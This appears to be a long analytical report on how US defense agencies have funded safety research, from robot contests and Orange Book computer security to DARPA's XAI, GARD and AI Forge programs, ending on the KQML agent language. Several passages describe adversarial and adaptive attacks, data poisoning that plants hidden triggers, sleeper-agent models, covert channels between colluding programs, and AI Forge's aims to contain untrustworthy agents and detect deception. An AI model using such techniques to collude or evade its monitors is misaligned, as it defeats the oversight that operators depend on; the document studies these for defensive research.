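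The main published measure of progress was size. In the last experiment, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, the two companies' systems operated together with more than 300 robots. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) gives no figures for collisions, lost robots or failed missions. Building a larger swarm is an achievement, because its radio links, batteries and software are harder to manage. But it is hard to tell from a swarm's size whether its robots behave well when some fail or receive false information.

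In mid-October 2026, DARPA tested four cooperating ground robots at Fort Knox in Kentucky in response to a request from European allies. The robots crossed rolling country, searched for enemy forces, and detected, tracked and engaged simulated threats, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*. A human operator had to approve any engagement. The test showed that four robots could complete this sequence together. DARPA would need to run the sequence many times and publish the errors to show how often the robots miss a target or pick out the wrong one.

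In both the OFFSET and Fort Knox demonstrations, all the robots served one commander. The demonstrations could therefore reveal miscoordination, but not how machines with different principals settle a conflict. The Urban Challenge came closer to testing this, although it involved only cars governed by a traffic code.

### What contests are good for

Contests are a cheap way to bring new people to a problem. Of the 195 teams that applied in 2005, 160 were new, and the 43 semifinalist teams had more than 1,000 members. DARPA spent about $9.8 million on the event, including the prize, which was little compared with the sums that Myers estimated for a change of topic in biomedicine. Thomas Strat, the contest's deputy director, told AFCEA that many university laboratories had talent but "are not focused on anything", and that DARPA had given them an application.

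Much of the money came from sponsors, including Volkswagen and Red Bull for Stanford. A robot race is fun to enter and makes good television. A contest to stop bidding agents from colluding would have neither advantage, and its organizers would probably have to pay the entrants.

Contests also expose failures that a laboratory could edit out of a video. Robotics laboratories had released many impressive videos before 2015, but Atkeson and colleagues wrote that most robots did poorly once their builders no longer controlled the test, and concluded that "there is something wrong with robotics". Software that had worked perfectly on a team's own replica of the course failed on DARPA's supposedly identical one. One team had trouble because a drill bit was slightly longer than the one it had practiced with.

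The replicas also support the main objection to contests, that teams build for the course. DARPA has tried several remedies. It kept the desert route secret and held back the city checkpoints until the last minutes. Between the 2013 trials and the 2015 finals, it removed the safety tethers and external power, gave teams a single hour for all eight tasks and made communication worse. Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* reports that 10 of 23 teams still earned more than half the points in the finals, compared with three of 16 in the trials. The surprise task was a weaker remedy because teams knew enough about it to prepare. DARPA also made some things easier. According to Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* (2015), only one of the eight tasks in the original proposal was left unchanged.

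A recent DARPA program, RACER, tested off-road vehicles in eight major experiments instead of one race. Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* reports DARPA's claim that the software can adapt to new terrain in about a day, while earlier systems needed weeks. Adaptation time is a useful measure because a team cannot improve it just by learning one course. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) presents the program as fulfilling the promise of the Grand Challenge, 20 years later.

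Changing the race course does little to help contests reveal rare failures. The 23 vehicles in the 2005 race drove a combined 1,100 miles or so, while American drivers cause roughly one death for every 80 million miles. By the rule of thumb for failure-free runs, a driverless car would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe. Physical contests will never come close to that distance. Software contests might provide enough trials, because playoffs between teams of AI agents, such as those DARPA plans for DICE, can be repeated many times at little cost. To learn about rare failures from them, the organizers would have to count the disasters as well as the wins.

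## Military definitions of a secure system: computer security

Computer security is the closest precedent for a military agency paying for AI safety. From the late 1960s, the US armed forces funded research intended solely to prevent harm. They were also its most important customer, so they largely decided what "secure" meant.

### Sharing a computer with a spy

The problem arose with time-sharing, which ARPA had supported since Licklider's day and which put several people's programs and data in one computer's memory at once. At a university, the main worry was that one program might accidentally overwrite another. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) describes a 1967 speech in which Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA) said that a military computer had to treat users' programs as hostile. Some commercial computers already stopped one program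 from writing in another's memory. Because a spy only needs to read data, Peters wanted computers to prevent unauthorized reading as well.

By 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances, including some with none, to share a computer that held files at several levels of secrecy. No computer on the market could do this safely, so the Air Force bought separate machines, ran secret jobs at night with the outside terminals disconnected, or cleared every user to the highest level. That year Major Roger Schell of the Air Force commissioned a panel to find a solution. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the panel estimated that such precautions raised costs by about 40%. The precautions therefore accounted for roughly $100 million of an annual data processing bill of about $347 million (347 − 347/1.4).

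The panel estimated that breaking into a typical system cost much less, under $3,000 including a month of one person's work. After one such exercise, engineers spent 10 to 15 person-years making over 250 repairs to a large system. The panel thought an attacker could still get into a repaired system for about $8,000.

More testing would not show whether a system was secure. No known "tiger team" of friendly attackers had ever failed to break into a system, and the panel pointed out that if one did, the team might simply not have been good enough. The panel instead proposed a "reference monitor", a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program. It must be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough for people to analyze completely. One operating system the panel examined had at least 200,000 instructions. MITRE, a research company that worked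 for the Air Force, later built a demonstration "security kernel", the software part of a reference monitor, with about 1,000 instructions.

The panel recommended spending $8 million on a prototype. It also complained that ARPA's projects followed their investigators' interests and did not together form a solution.

### No reading up, no writing down

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE supplied a definition of security, in work that the Air Force funded between 1972 and 1976. Their model has subjects, which are users and the programs acting for them, and objects, such as files. Each has a level: unclassified, confidential, secret or top secret. In simplified form, the two main rules are:

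- A subject may read an object only if the subject's level is at least as high as the object's.
- A subject may write to an object only if the object's level is at least as high as the subject's.

The ban on reading more secret files extends the ordinary rule for paper documents, while the ban on writing to less secret ones addresses a danger that paper documents do not pose. If an officer with a secret clearance uses a text editor that a spy has modified, the editor can read the officer's secret files because it acts for the officer. Without the ban on writing to less secret files, it could copy them into an unclassified file for the spy to collect. Such a program is called a Trojan horse, and the ban prevents this leak even if no one detects the program.

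Bell and LaPadula also proved that security, defined this way, is inductive, meaning that a system which starts in a secure state stays secure as long as every change obeys the rules. An evaluator could therefore check the kinds of change a system allows instead of imagining every possible attack. Schell told an Air Force audience in 1979 that a kernel design following the model precisely was "penetration-proof".

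In 1985 John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory described "System Z", which responds to any request by lowering every subject and object to the lowest security level. Everyone can then read everything, but nobody is reading above their own level, so McLean argued that the model's security theorem still holds. Specialists disagreed about whether this refuted the model. At the least, it is a warning that a system can meet a formal definition of security and still fail to protect secrets.

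Real computers also needed exceptions. The software that runs a shared printer has to read top-secret files, so the ban on writing to lower classification levels would stop it from sending anything to the queue for unclassified documents. Designers exempted such programs as "trusted subjects" and then had to show that each one could be trusted.

Information could also leak without anyone breaking the rules. Suppose a top-secret Trojan horse and an unclassified program can both open an unclassified file, and the computer blocks changes to a file while another program is reading it. The Trojan horse opens the file to signal a 1 and leaves it alone to signal a 0. The unclassified program repeatedly tries to write to the file, and records a 1 when the write fails and a 0 when it succeeds. This is called a covert channel. Designers in the 1970s found that they could slow such channels down but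 not remove them all, and that blocking them often made the computer much slower for legitimate users.

Two programs that secretly cooperate against the wishes of a computer's owner are colluding, in the sense researchers now use for AI agents. The military definition of security therefore led people to study this multi-agent problem closely decades before multi-agent AI safety had a name.

### The Orange Book

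The Air Force abruptly cut off its funding in 1976. Stephen Walker, who had run ARPA's computer security work before moving to the Pentagon, tried to revive the effort. He wanted companies to build security into their ordinary products, and in 1980 he proposed that a center at the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, should evaluate those products. Walker recalled that when he explained this to Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, Inman pounded his desk and said, "I will never let that happen"; the center went to the NSA instead.

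Its standard, which the Department of Defense (1985) issued as the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, is usually called the Orange Book. It sorted computer systems into four divisions:

| Division | Protection | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| D | little or none | none |
| C | users decide who else may use their files | testing |
| B | fixed rules based on secrecy labels, as in Bell and LaPadula's model | testing, with a formal model of the rules in the higher classes |
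| A | the same kind of rules | formal verification of the design, and testing |

The standard's introduction said that it placed "particular emphasis on preventing the disclosure of data". To earn the top grade, A1, a developer had to use verification software endorsed by the NSA's center to show that a mathematical specification of the system agreed with the security model.

Nobody had to prove that the finished program matched its specification. Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, who had built a leading automated theorem prover, called this a "travesty of mathematical proof", because a secure design is no help if the program departs from it. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI defended the choice, arguing that proofs about code were irrelevant if the specification was wrong and that finding flaws in designs would bring the quickest benefit.

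The decision to stop verification at the design was mainly practical. In the early 1980s a highly trained specialist could verify perhaps two to six lines of code a day, and probably fewer than 200 people had the skill. The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) built a security kernel for its VAX computers with almost 50,000 statements. At four a day, verifying it would have taken one person more than 50 years. A civilian agency would have run into the same limit, but it would probably not have shared the emphasis on preventing disclosure.

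### A fraud that obeys every rule

Suppose a bank labels its account records and the clerks who handle them "confidential". A clerk decides to steal $5,000 by moving it from a customer who has $9,000 to an accomplice who has $200.

The reading rule allows the clerk to open both records because the levels are equal, and the writing rule allows the clerk to enter the new balances, $4,000 and $5,200, for the same reason. The ordinary file permissions allow it too, because making transfers is part of the clerk's job. No confidential information has reached anyone without clearance, but the customer has lost $5,000. An A1 computer would have allowed this theft while working exactly as designed. The audit records that the Orange Book required might help the bank identify the clerk afterwards.

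David Clark, whose list of the internet's goals had left out security, made a broader version of this objection in 1987 with David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst and Whinney. They argued that businesses cared more about preventing improper changes to data, known as integrity, than about preventing disclosure. Their alternative drew on two old bookkeeping practices.

One is the well-formed transaction, in which employees can change the records only through approved procedures that keep the books consistent. A transfer, for example, must subtract from one account whatever it adds to another. This would stop a clerk from typing in a larger balance, but it would not stop the theft above, because the two accounts hold $9,200 in total before and after. The other practice is separation of duties, in which one employee enters a transfer and another must approve it. The thief would then need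 to deceive or recruit a colleague.

Clark and Wilson's model is also inductive. If the records start out valid and every approved procedure keeps them valid, they stay valid. But someone has to check each procedure, which requires knowing what a particular company's records mean. A secrecy label works the same way on a weapons plan as on a payroll file, so one set of rules and one grading scheme could cover every military computer. That convenience probably helped keep attention on confidentiality, apart from the military's need for it.

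The military model also assumes one authority that decides who may know what. A bank's owners, clerks and customers have different interests, and separation of duties helps protect them from one another. In the terms used for AI agents, a bank has to deal with several principals.

The NSA's center co-sponsored a workshop that October in response to the criticism, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. In *Computer Security Policy Issues*, Ware (1987) considered whether the aims of defense and commerce could be reconciled. Military researchers had studied integrity, which MITRE modeled in the early 1970s, but MacKenzie and Pottinger conclude that it was never as prominent a concern as confidentiality.

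### What the money built

Formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, was an academic subject with few customers when the armed forces took an interest. In the 1970s, government agencies concerned with secure computing gave SRI a series of grants to develop it. The SRI group used Boyer and Moore's theorem prover, and one member, Richard Feiertag, built an influential tool that traced how information flowed between the variables in a specification and detected covert channels. The tool suited a sponsor worried about leaks, but it would have been less useful to a bank that wanted to check whether its balances were right.

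Progress was slow. SRI spent seven years on its Provably Secure Operating System and produced a 400-page specification. In the final report, SRI joked that the initials might stand for "potentially secure operating system". A team at the University of California, Los Angeles, verified 35 to 40% of a kernel and never finished.

The NSA's center endorsed three sets of verification software, but the developers had to convert them to run on Multics, the center's operating system, while other users were moving to stand-alone machines. Endorsed tools also came under export controls. Walker complained that the NSA had used up everyone's energy on the conversions and then restricted who could see the results.

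The market for the most secure computers was tiny. Honeywell's SCOMP, the first system to earn an A1 rating, sold fewer than 30 copies. When Honeywell planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% over the grade below, so the company did no more formal work on the successor. DEC canceled its VAX kernel after successful field tests because it expected too few buyers. Even government buyers often asked for strong security and then waived the requirement, so the military did not reliably buy systems that met its own definition of security.

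Probably no one else would have funded formal verification on the same scale, because civilian buyers were mostly content with division C features. Defense money therefore seems to have expanded this work more than it drew researchers away from integrity. But it clearly influenced the choice of problem, since the Orange Book's highest grade certified a property that banks did not particularly need.

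### Verified software in a helicopter

In the 2010s DARPA used formal verification to counter another danger, an attacker taking control of a vehicle. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS) worked with Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013 a red team of professional attackers broke into the original version. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an account by the developers of the seL4 kernel, the team could have crashed the helicopter or sent it wherever they liked.

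The defense relied on seL4, which has about 10,000 lines of code. Its developers had proved that the code, and not only the design, behaves as specified. They had also proved integrity, meaning that no component can change another's data unless the system's policy allows it, and confidentiality, meaning that none can read another's data without permission. A helicopter needs both, since an attacker who can send it false commands does not need to learn any secrets.

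Boeing's engineers used seL4 to divide the helicopter's mission computer into compartments. They left the camera software on an ordinary Linux system, which they expected to have flaws, and let it communicate with the rest of the computer only through narrow channels. The software that received the camera's data checked the data before using it.

The program's structure helped academic researchers take part. Fisher explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that only Boeing's engineers had access to the helicopter, so researchers developed their tools on an open-source quadcopter that everyone could use. Boeing then applied the tools to the helicopter. This approach combined open research with a restricted military product much better than the NSA's handling of its endorsed tools did.

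DARPA's *HACMS* describes the tests that followed. The red team had six weeks to break into the modified helicopter and failed. DARPA then gave the attackers control of the camera's compartment, and they could not get out of it. In February 2017 they tried again during a flight with two test pilots on board. The attack compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter flew safely and the pilots noticed no difference.

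By the Anderson panel's reasoning, a failed attack is weak evidence on its own that a system is secure. This failed attack is more convincing because the proofs explain why the attackers stayed where they were. DARPA slightly overstates the result when it says they were "mathematically guaranteed" to do so. The developers of seL4 write that the connection between their theorems and the security of the whole system "remains informal", and their proofs don't cover covert timing channels.

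HACMS only partly supports the idea that the earlier military spending paid off. In *The HACMS program*, Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) attribute the progress to faster processors, more automation and the decision to write code and proofs together, among other things. They single out two advances, seL4 and the verified compiler CompCert. An Australian team had published the main proof of seL4 in 2009, before HACMS began, and CompCert came from France. Neither was one of the NSA's endorsed tools.

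DARPA has since applied the HACMS tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. In December 2023 it named HACMS its most impactful program with ten years' hindsight, according to *SMACCM*, a project page by Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4.

The method works best when keeping components apart is enough to prevent the harm. The developers of seL4 expect it to help less when safety depends on the behavior of many trusted components, or when the system's structure changes as it runs. Groups of AI agents often have both features. Isolation could stop a compromised agent from seizing another agent's controls, but agents could still deceive each other or collude through the messages they are allowed to send.

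## Defense programs on explaining, hardening and controlling AI systems

The proofs that protected the helicopter required a precise statement of what each piece of code should do. Nobody can write such a statement for a neural network that recognizes vehicles in photographs, because the network learns from examples instead of following rules its builders wrote. When DARPA took up the safety of machine learning in the late 2010s, it needed other tasks that a team could finish and an evaluator could score.

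### Explaining decisions to users

DARPA's Explainable AI program (XAI) ran from 2017 to 2021, with David Gunning as its first manager. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2017) justified the program with six questions that users could not answer about AI systems, such as why a system had done something, when it would fail and how to correct an error. These questions cover much of what worries people about opaque systems. The program made them testable by measuring whether an explanation changed what participants in an experiment understood, felt or did.

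According to Gunning and Aha in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, most teams in the program built learning systems that were easier to explain, along with interfaces to present the explanations. Another team studied the psychology of explanation and helped the evaluator, the Naval Research Laboratory, decide what to measure. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review for the program, has a chapter and an appendix on testing such systems with people. The main measures were users' satisfaction, their ability to predict the system, their performance on a task, and whether they trusted the system when they should. Correcting the system's errors counted only as extra credit.

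One team ran its final experiment in a small custom game within StarCraft 2, a strategy video game. Participants played alone, then with an AI helper, and then with the helper and explanations of its behavior. They chose when to use the helper, so anyone who learned its strengths and weaknesses could score better. According to *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), the team's own account, the game had to be hard enough for help to matter but simple enough to train an agent for. The team found that people formed wildly wrong ideas of how an AI worked and were slow to give them up. Many agents that scored well were too brittle to lend themselves to explanation.

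About 12,700 people took part in the program's user studies, most of them without supervision, according to the retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021). Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but no single kind of explanation suited everyone. Explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for users to need them, and complicated ones could make performance worse by giving users too much to think about. Explanations helped most when the AI was wrong or faced an unusual case. One team found that people trusted a system considerably more when they could also give it advice.

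Raising users' trust in an AI is risky. Suppose an AI makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. Without explanations, a user accepts 70 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. With explanations, the user accepts 78 right ones and 18 wrong ones. Measured trust has gone up, because the user accepts 96 recommendations instead of 80. The user still makes 80 correct decisions, counting both right recommendations accepted and wrong ones rejected (70 + 10 before, 78 + 2 after). But the user now acts on 18 wrong recommendations instead of 10, which could matter a great deal if they concern targets.

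Bansal and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), which combined 90 studies, found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust, but this cannot show whether that trust was warranted. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) collects reported negative effects of explanations and warns that differences between studies make them hard to compare fairly.

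User experiments were also a poor way to score some explanations that matter for safety. An engineer may need a long technical account of a network's inner workings, but the program wanted explanations for users, and a volunteer with an hour to spare could not use such an account. Volunteers also cannot tell whether an explanation is true of the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) showed that some methods for highlighting the important parts of an image gave almost the same picture even after part of the network was randomized. Users could be pleased with such a picture and learn very little from it about the network's decision.

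Much of the later research has taken up the engineer's version of the question. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic identified millions of internal patterns in one of the company's language models and changed the model's behavior by strengthening or weakening some of them. Changing the patterns tests an explanation against the network itself, which XAI's user studies could not do.

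### Hardening systems against deception

In 2019 DARPA announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a program on attacks that make a learning system see or hear the wrong thing. In the standard example, an attacker changes an image so slightly that people notice nothing, but a network mislabels it. Given an image *x* with the correct label *y*, the attacker looks for a change *δ* such that

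f(x + δ) ≠ y, with every element of δ between −ε and ε

where *f* is the network and *ε* is the largest change the attacker may make to any color value. A common limit is 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values, each of which can move to any of 17 levels, so there are up to 17³⁰⁷² possible changes, a number with almost 3,800 digits. Nobody can try them all. The accuracy that a team reports "under attack" is only the accuracy against the attacks somebody thought of, and the Anderson panel had made the same complaint about tiger teams in 1972.

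The formula is one example of a threat model, a statement of what an attacker knows, wants and can change. GARD's evaluators used several threat models. In some tests the attacker knew everything about the network and its defense, and in others the attacker saw only the network's outputs. Some attackers altered the input while the system was in use, and others poisoned the training data by adding bad examples so that the network learned a hidden trigger. Attackers could change pixels directly or print a patterned patch and place it in front of the camera. The tests covered satellite images, video, speech and traffic signs. Limits such as *ε* made it possible to score a defense, but the score applied only to attacks within those limits, so a defense that scored well against tiny changes to every pixel could still fail against one large sticker.

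The program released its main tools to the public. Two Six Technologies built Armory, a platform that runs attacks and defenses in a repeatable way. IBM contributed its Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defenses. MITRE supplied APRICOT, a set of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in real surroundings. Google Research added "test dummies", defenses with known flaws for researchers to practice on.

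Researchers needed practice in testing defenses because a defense can look stronger than it is. Most attacks compute how each pixel affects the network's error, then change every pixel in the direction that increases it. If a defense first rounds each color value to one of a few levels, a very small change to a pixel usually has no effect, so the attack finds no direction to follow and the defense looks strong. An attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out when computing the direction, then use the resulting change against the full system. This is called an adaptive attack.

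*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, examined nine defenses from a leading conference. Seven relied on hiding the gradients that attackers use, and the researchers broke six of those completely and the other partly. Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated 13 more defenses in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, although the defenses' developers had tried to test them against adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a specific defense.

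Many of these defenses would have scored well on a fixed shared test, like those for speech, because the test's attacks would not have adapted to them. GARD could standardize the software and the threat models, but someone still had to invent a new attack for each new defense, which takes skilled labor and is hard for a program manager to schedule.

In 2024 DARPA began handing GARD's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. A newer program, SABER, is meant to build a team that attacks military AI systems under realistic conditions. The same problem has since appeared in language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues bypassed 12 recent defenses against malicious instructions, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. GARD was named for guaranteeing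 robustness, but nobody can do that in general, so its lasting contribution seems to be better ways of testing defenses.

### How AI Forge got its list

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a DARPA program on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. DARPA was to work with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests commercial AI models. The request did not include research on groups of agents.

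*Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025), published a month before the plan, listed preparing for a world with many advanced agents among the urgent technical problems for federal research. When the plan appeared, Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy welcomed the DARPA program in the institute's collection of reactions, but said it should also take on neglected subjects such as multi-agent interactions.

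The program became AI Forge. In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models, and chief AI officers from more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies. DARPA's report, *AI Forge*, says the workshop reached consensus on the program's research challenges, and also draws on conversations with the people who wrote the Action Plan. Universities are to do the research and could choose among the problems, but the report does not list them among the participants, and they had little visible part in setting the problems.

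DARPA published the report on 1 June 2026 and plans to revise it every six months. It sets fifteen challenges:

| Area | The five challenges, in brief |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | finding the internal causes of a decision; tracing failures that build up over many steps; automating explanations; explaining agents' plans and actions; judging AI systems that do science |
| Control | models that follow their operators' intent; records of where a system's parts came from; containment; intervention during use; tests that predict performance in the field |
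| Adversarial robustness | poisoned training data; attackers that adapt; groups with subverted agents; systems that learn during use; credible measures of robustness |

The list reflects lessons from the earlier programs. The interpretability challenges are to identify the causes of a model's behavior and to avoid "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that make people trust a system too much. The robustness challenges are to build defenses that hold up against adversaries who probe and adapt.

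### What the wording includes

The only challenge devoted to multi-agent systems, listed under adversarial robustness, is to keep a group cooperating "even when individual agents or communications have been subverted by an adversary". In one example, a captured agent feeds false information to the others. In another, an attacker takes over several agents and coordinates them. Researchers are to design protocols that work with untrustworthy members, incentives that resist manipulation, and ways to find and isolate a subverted agent.

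Most of the failures Hammond and colleagues describe involve no attacker. Nobody had subverted the nine agents that all chose the same service, or the two driving models that learned different national conventions. The German petrol stations' pricing algorithms were probably doing what their owners bought them to do. A team studying these cases under AI Forge would have to add an attacker or apply under another heading.

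Some of the research on subverted agents could still help with agents that go wrong by themselves. Computer scientists call a fault Byzantine if a member of a system behaves arbitrarily or deceptively instead of simply stopping. A classic result is that without signed messages, a group of *n* members can reach agreement despite *f* such faults only if *n* is at least 3*f* + 1, so ten agents can tolerate three. Protocols for reaching agreement this way work whether an enemy, a bug or a badly learned goal caused the fault. They would help much less if all ten agents ran on the same model and made the same mistake, because the agents would all agree and there would be no dissenting member to isolate.

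The challenge on continual learning, in which a system keeps learning from new data while in use, goes further by settling a safety question in advance. Its premise is that "the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks", and the task for researchers is to secure the process against poisoning. The stated reason is that periodic retraining may be too slow when threats change quickly. That may well be true for an electronic warfare system that meets a new signal every hour. It is less obviously true for a logistics system, where a frozen model with monthly updates might be nearly as useful and much easier to check. A study of when to prefer the frozen model would be valuable to a commander, but it would not meet the challenge, which is to make continual learning secure.

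The report's control challenges also address failures that don't involve an enemy. These include cases where a system ends up with the wrong goal, either because its designers specified the goal badly or because it learned something in training that fails in new situations. The containment challenge assumes that an agent may be untrustworthy because its goals differ from its operators'. Other challenges involve building models that recognize when they are unsure and seek human guidance, and finding ways to correct or pause a system during a mission.

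The last control challenge is to develop tests for deception and goal drift that account for agents behaving differently when they recognize a test. It also includes estimating "rare but catastrophic failures instead of just average-case performance", which the usual shared test leaves out. So misalignment is on a defense agency's agenda despite the mission framing. Researchers who care about misalignment seem to have noticed. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI alignment researchers, passed on the program manager's invitation and called the project a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military use.

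But these challenges mostly describe one system and its operator, and the multi-agent challenge describes a team and its enemy. Neither directly covers failures among several loyal agents, or between agents that serve different principals. A broad reading could include some of these failures. For example, the interpretability challenge on long chains of interactions might cover a failure that several agents produced together. A proposal on bargaining between two companies' agents would be harder to fit, because none of the fifteen questions is about reaching a fair or stable agreement.

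### Does industry neglect these problems?

The agencies justify AI Forge by arguing that these problems have no immediate commercial payoff, so companies leave them "underfunded and under-explored". NSF made much the same argument in its own announcement.

This is hard to reconcile with what the leading laboratories publish in the three broad areas. Anthropic has a large interpretability program, and in 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of tools for looking inside its open models. On misaligned goals, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models with hidden harmful behavior and found that standard safety training did not remove it (*Sleeper Agents*, 2024). Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets out a research plan covering misuse and misalignment. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind contributed to *The Attacker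 Moves Second*.

The AI Forge report seems to rely on industry research. In its challenge on poisoned data, the report warns that a "trivially small, constant number of manipulated files" can be enough. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute had reported in October 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a hidden trigger in models of very different sizes.

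The argument is more convincing for particular military requirements. Few commercial customers need an agent that can work across several classification levels without leaking information to a lower one, or evidence that would satisfy a weapons certification official. Publication is also a poor measure of whether a problem gets enough attention, because the laboratories could publish dozens of papers on deception and still do far too little about it.

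Program manager Matthew Marge gave a different and in some ways better reason in DARPA's announcement of the program, *AI Forge* (2026). He said that companies have the largest models and the computing power, universities do fundamental research and train people, and some work needs both. That could justify funding academic interpretability research even though companies already do a lot of it.

If the agencies chose problems mainly because companies neglect them, the multi-agent challenge would probably be different. A company that sells agents has a strong reason to stop attackers from taking them over, because its customers would blame it. It has less reason to study what happens when its well-behaved agents interact with a competitor's, since the harm may fall on third parties and no single company can fix it. The second problem is closer to what the agencies say they are looking for,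 but it has no obvious military user, and the companies and defense officials at the workshop had little reason to raise it.

### From challenges to projects

The report invites research, but the selection process will decide what gets studied. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information issued with the report, asked universities to describe their capabilities and rank the three areas by interest. DARPA received nearly 130 responses, which it takes as a sign of nationwide demand. Since the request allowed only one response per university and committed nobody to anything, the number is better evidence of interest in the money than of interest in any particular problem.

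The request described plans for several awards a year, worth $750,000 to $3 million or more and lasting up to a year. *About AI Forge*, a guide by GovSignals, the company that operates the program's online platform, gives the rules for the forum that manages the projects. Riverside Research, a nonprofit, runs the competition. A governing council chooses which teams present at a "Pitch Day" and then picks the winners. Projects run for 12 months and end with a demonstration to the council. The first cycle capped budgets at $1.5 million, not counting computing.

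Each university may submit one abstract per cycle, on one challenge. If all 129 institutions in the forum applied and spread themselves evenly across the fifteen challenges, the multi-agent challenge would receive eight or nine abstracts. With only several awards a year, many challenges would get none. The limit also means that universities do part of the selection themselves, and a researcher with an unusual idea has to compete against colleagues whose work fits the list more closely.

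The short projects have the same effect. AI Forge's awards are large enough to matter by the standard of Myers's biomedical study, but a team with 12 months and a demonstration due at the end can't spend long learning a new field. The program will probably mostly fund people who already work on interpretability, control or robustness. Access to large models and computing power could attract others, because many universities can't afford them.

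Principal investigators must be US citizens or permanent residents, and other foreign researchers need approval before the pitch stage. But the research is unclassified, and DARPA wants teams to release their results under open-source licenses. Researchers outside the program should then be able to use the results, as they could with GARD's tools.

The guide lists 13 government sponsors, and all but NSF and CAISI belong to the military or the intelligence agencies. CAISI has since become CAISSI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its evaluations of security risks concentrate on "demonstrable" ones such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. These descriptions don't suggest that the military and intelligence sponsors or CAISSI would push strongly for research on slow, diffuse failures among AI agents that belong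 to many different owners.

The first cycle has closed, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*, but the company's guide shows no active projects, and DARPA does not appear to have announced any awards. GovSignals has already posted a second version of the challenge list, which has nine challenges instead of fifteen and adds a fourth area, assurance, which covers how to justify continued trust in a system as conditions change. One new challenge concerns controlling AI systems that carry out research and development on their own.

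None of the nine titles mentions groups of agents or continual learning. Both subjects could still be studied under broader challenges, such as preserving a mission against adaptive adversaries. But a team that began with the multi-agent challenge might then have to describe its next project as defense against an attacker, which would take it further from studying failures that occur without one.

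## Agent communication programs, from KQML to MATHBAC

AI Forge's multi-agent challenge concerns a team of agents that an enemy might subvert. DARPA has funded research on groups of software agents since about 1990, but most of it had the more basic aim of getting programs from different developers to work together at all.

### A common language for programs

In the 1980s, researchers built many expert systems and databases that stored knowledge in incompatible forms. The Knowledge Sharing Effort, which began around 1990, tried to connect them. Labrou and Finin, in *History, State of the Art and Challenges for Agent Communication Languages*, describe it as a project of dozens of academic and industrial researchers, with fairly modest government funding, largely from DARPA. The researchers divided into working groups that each drafted part of a shared standard, rather than competing for a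 score. One group wrote the Knowledge Interchange Format (KIF), a logical notation for facts. Another worked on ontologies, vocabularies that define a subject's terms. A third produced the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), in which programs could send each other questions, answers and requests.

KQML borrowed from speech act theory, a branch of philosophy that treats speaking as a kind of action. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) illustrates the idea with soccer. A referee who says "foul" changes the state of the game, but a fan who says it only informs or misinforms other people. A KQML message therefore states what kind of act it is as well as what it is about. Suppose a program that plans military shipments needs to know how many berths are free at a port. It could send this message:

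```
(ask-one
   :sender      planner
   :receiver    port-database
   :reply-with  question-7
   :language    KIF
   :ontology    harbors
   :content     (free-berths savannah ?number))
```

The first word, the performative, names the act, here a request for a single answer. The planner could instead use "subscribe" to ask for an update whenever the number changed. The next three lines handle delivery, and the reply will repeat the label "question-7". The language and ontology lines specify the question's notation and vocabulary. The last line is the question, with a question mark before the unknown value. The database would answer with a "tell" message containing the number.

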